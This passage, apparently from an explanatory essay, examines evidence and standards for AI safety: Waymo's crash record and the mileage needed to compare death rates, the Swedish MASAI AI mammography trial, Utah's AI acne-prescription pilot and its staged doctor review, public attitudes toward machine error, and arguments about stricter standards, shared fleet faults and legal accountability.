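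The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had an AI model read the descriptions of 26 crashes in which the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only seven that way. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about a crash in which one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo points out that NHTSA can investigate its reports and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study supports Waymo's conclusion, although it also had to rely on the company's mileage figures.

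### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate, which was then 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The figure follows from the 3/n rule that makes aircraft software so hard to test.

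Waymo has driven almost that far, but with one death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but fatality figures for human drivers also include crashes they didn't cause, so a fair comparison has to include this death. Counting it raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

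The human rate is also uncertain. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would cut the death-free distance to about 224 million miles. But a national rate includes rural roads and freeways. Even among Waymo's cities, the human rate of serious-injury crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

The 275 million miles would show only that driverless cars were no worse than people. To show that they are better, Kalra and Paddock use

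n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²,

where n is the number of miles, h is the human death rate per mile and a is the automated one. The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If the cars have 20 percent fewer deaths, the test takes about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If they have 5 percent fewer, it takes 215 billion.

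A large advantage is much easier to prove. The formula is unreliable when very few deaths are expected, so this case needs an exact calculation. Suppose driverless cars have 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, similar to their reduction in injury crashes. They would then have an 87 percent chance of no more than two deaths in 580 million miles, which is few enough to establish that their rate is below the human one. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would reach 580 million around the start of 2028.

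Until then, the evidence about deaths is indirect. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is a company's simulation of known crashes, so it can't reveal new kinds of failure. The low number of serious injuries is better evidence, because the count comes from real roads and includes deaths.

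Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. Waymo's record fits that conclusion, since most of the evidence comes from taxis already carrying the public.

### AI in breast cancer screening

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of that work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings (HealthDay, 2026).

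According to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, but it did not make the diagnosis. In earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), this arrangement reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers.

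Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the system misses fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore reports the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

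| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had about 82 interval cancers and the other group about 93, a difference of 12 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the study did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, although ecancer describes the result as a reduction. The researchers did show what they had set out to show, that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse.

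The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Based on these percentages, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance could explain part of the gap. Some of the other 65 cancers might have been found years later, in which case finding them early could help, and some might never have caused harm. The trial measured the accuracy of screening, not deaths from breast cancer.

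Even so, the trial provides a much fairer comparison than Waymo's record, because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial tested only a modest substitution and doesn't support removing radiologists altogether. The result applies most directly to the AI system and Swedish screening programme studied.

A missed cancer may take two years to appear, so a clinic that introduced the software and waited for complaints would learn about its errors very late. The trial could find them because the researchers followed both groups for two years.

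### Utah's acne prescriptions

In a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, Utah is letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month.

The state limited the harm an error could do before it knew how often errors would happen. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software treats only adults, doesn't cover severe acne and offers only medicines that patients put on their skin. It chooses from preapproved treatments using facial photographs and answers to set questions. A poor choice of cream will usually mean irritated skin or a few weeks without improvement, whereas isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects.

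Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them |
| Final stage | Reviews a sample each week |

A doctor can prevent a mistake in the first stage but can only shorten its effects in the second. The second stage works for a cream that a patient can stop using the next day, but it would not work for a drug whose first dose could do permanent harm.

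Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the software's recommendations. This figure doesn't give the software's error rate, because acne often has several reasonable treatments, and a clinician can also agree with a wrong recommendation. It also doesn't distinguish between recommending a slightly weaker cream and missing an infection or skin cancer.

The pilot is too small to detect rare harm. If none of 500 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. The weekly samples also won't quickly reveal a small decline in quality. If a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1 percent are wrong, the chance of seeing a wrong one that week is only 18 percent. Both limits are tolerable for mild creams but wouldn't be for more dangerous drugs. The three stages also don't include a comparison group, so the pilot can't show whether the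 software prescribes better than a doctor.

Nolla argues that many people would otherwise wait a long time for treatment or go without. As with live captions, a mediocre service can be worth having when people would otherwise have none. But some medical professionals doubt that Utah's safeguards are enough. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department says its pilots are not endorsements and are meant to provide evidence before the state makes permanent policy.

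### How safe people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people would reject a machine that was only slightly safer than a person. In a 2019 study, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Comparing the risk levels that equal shares of people accepted, they found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about 100 times lower than the existing traffic risk.

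Human drivers have injury crashes at about 5.6 times the rate of Waymo's taxis, and serious-injury crashes at about 19 times the rate. Waymo therefore seems to meet the lower demand but not the higher one, although the survey asked about traffic deaths, for which Waymo has no reliable rate.

People's confidence in their own driving helps to explain these demands. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed more than 4,500 people for a 2021 paper and found that many consider themselves better than the average driver. To them, a car that is safer than the average driver can still seem more dangerous than driving themselves. Some of them must be mistaken about their ability, but a careful driver may be right to think the car would be more dangerous.

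In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 61 percent of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13 percent said they would trust one. Most respondents had probably never been in one. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that odd incidents were fuelling public concern despite the safety record, but it presents this as a general impression, not a survey result.

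People also accept harm from ordinary driving more readily than other threats to public health, according to research described in Streetsblog USA's *Studies and Reports*. In a British survey by Walker, Tapp and Davis, 75 percent agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17 percent agreed when the question was about driving and car fumes. People may therefore hold machines to a stricter standard partly because they are lenient towards a familiar danger.

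#### The effect of one visible error

In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had first seen how well the model performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

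People do not dislike machines in general. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people who had not seen any errors often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. In a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, people blamed the human driver more than the automated system for crashes in which the two shared control and both made mistakes.

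These experiments mostly involved forecasts or imaginary crashes, so they don't show how passengers would react to a real death. But they suggest that a company can lose public trust through a few conspicuous mistakes even if its overall record is good.

People can reasonably react more harshly to a machine's error than to a person's, because a fault in one driverless taxi may exist in all of them. But the harsher reaction is unreasonable when they treat a familiar kind of crash as new evidence, because the published crash rate already includes such crashes.

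### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They modelled 500 possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Introducing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in all 500 futures over the long term, and in most of them over the short term.

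RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios for self-driving cars. In one, people can buy cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver, and the cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives.

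Most of the benefit comes from later improvement. If cars that are 10 percent safer drove 5 percent of all miles at first, they would prevent only about 185 of the 37,000 annual deaths on American roads. The argument therefore depends on whether wide use makes the cars improve faster. Kalra and Groves assumed that it would, because the software learns from experience on the road.

Waymo's history weakens that assumption. Its taxis reached an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes while operating in only a few cities, so regulators may not have to choose between mass sales of barely better cars and a 20-year wait. But the same history supports the case against waiting for perfection, since further delay in those cities would mean more injuries.

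A public backlash could also change the result. Kalra said that a crash might halt the whole industry, and that the best time to introduce the cars probably lay between the two extremes. If a backlash ended driverless cars for good and waiting avoided that risk entirely, early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded about 47 percent. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband led a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that neither he nor the companies influenced the work.

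Cheap driverless travel might lead people to travel more. Waymo says total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel its safety benefit. That figure is too low, because if its cars crash 80 percent less per mile, five of their miles carry the risk of one human-driven mile. Each mile they replaced would have to generate more than four extra driverless miles before crashes increased.

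#### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

Automated cars can lower the average crash risk while raising the risk for careful drivers. A driver with half the average crash risk who switched to a car only 10 percent safer than average would face 80 percent more risk than before. If the car were 80 percent safer than average, the same driver's risk would fall by 60 percent. This objection is therefore strong against cars that are barely safer than average, but much weaker when the advantage is large.

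It also matters whether people outside the car are worse off. So far Waymo has had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists. All three groups benefit, but the figures can't show whether smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, do too.

Consent affects how people judge risk. In 1969 the engineer Starr estimated that the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk from activities people choose as from those imposed on them. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but they didn't agree to drunk or distracted human drivers either. If driverless cars reduce the danger to pedestrians, lack of consent is a poor reason to reject them, though it does justify telling people about trials and giving them a say in where the cars operate.

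#### Shared faults

A fault shared by a whole fleet could injure many people before anyone stopped it. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, which mainly blocked traffic. An attacker or a faulty update could do much more harm by making the cars speed up or ignore pedestrians.

A large safety advantage doesn't rule out a shared fault, but the fault would have to be very severe to cancel the benefit. If cars with 80 percent fewer deaths replaced all human drivers, they would prevent about 29,600 of 37,000 deaths a year. Shared faults would have to kill more people than that in an average year for the change to do more harm than good.

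The risk of a fault shared across a fleet is a reason to release updates to a few cars first, keep the ability to stop the fleet, and perhaps use several companies' software in one city. It is a weaker reason to demand a still lower rate of everyday crashes, since a system can have very few of those and still have a dangerous shared fault.

#### Uncertainty and accountability

Regulators can also reasonably demand a margin for uncertainty, for example by requiring the worst plausible rate, not just the measured one, to be below the human rate. Waymo passes that test for serious injuries, because the upper limit of its confidence interval is about 15 percent of the human rate, but it can't yet pass the test for deaths. As evidence accumulates, this reason for a stricter standard should disappear for the roads and software it covers.

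Accountability is necessary however good the safety record is. Someone injured by a driverless car still needs compensation, and a company that doesn't pay it has less reason to prevent the next crash. The law is unsettled in medicine too. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, who says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI prescriber bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but courts have hardly begun to decide such claims. ASCO AI in Oncology quotes Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, who asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal approval, since Utah can waive only its own rules.
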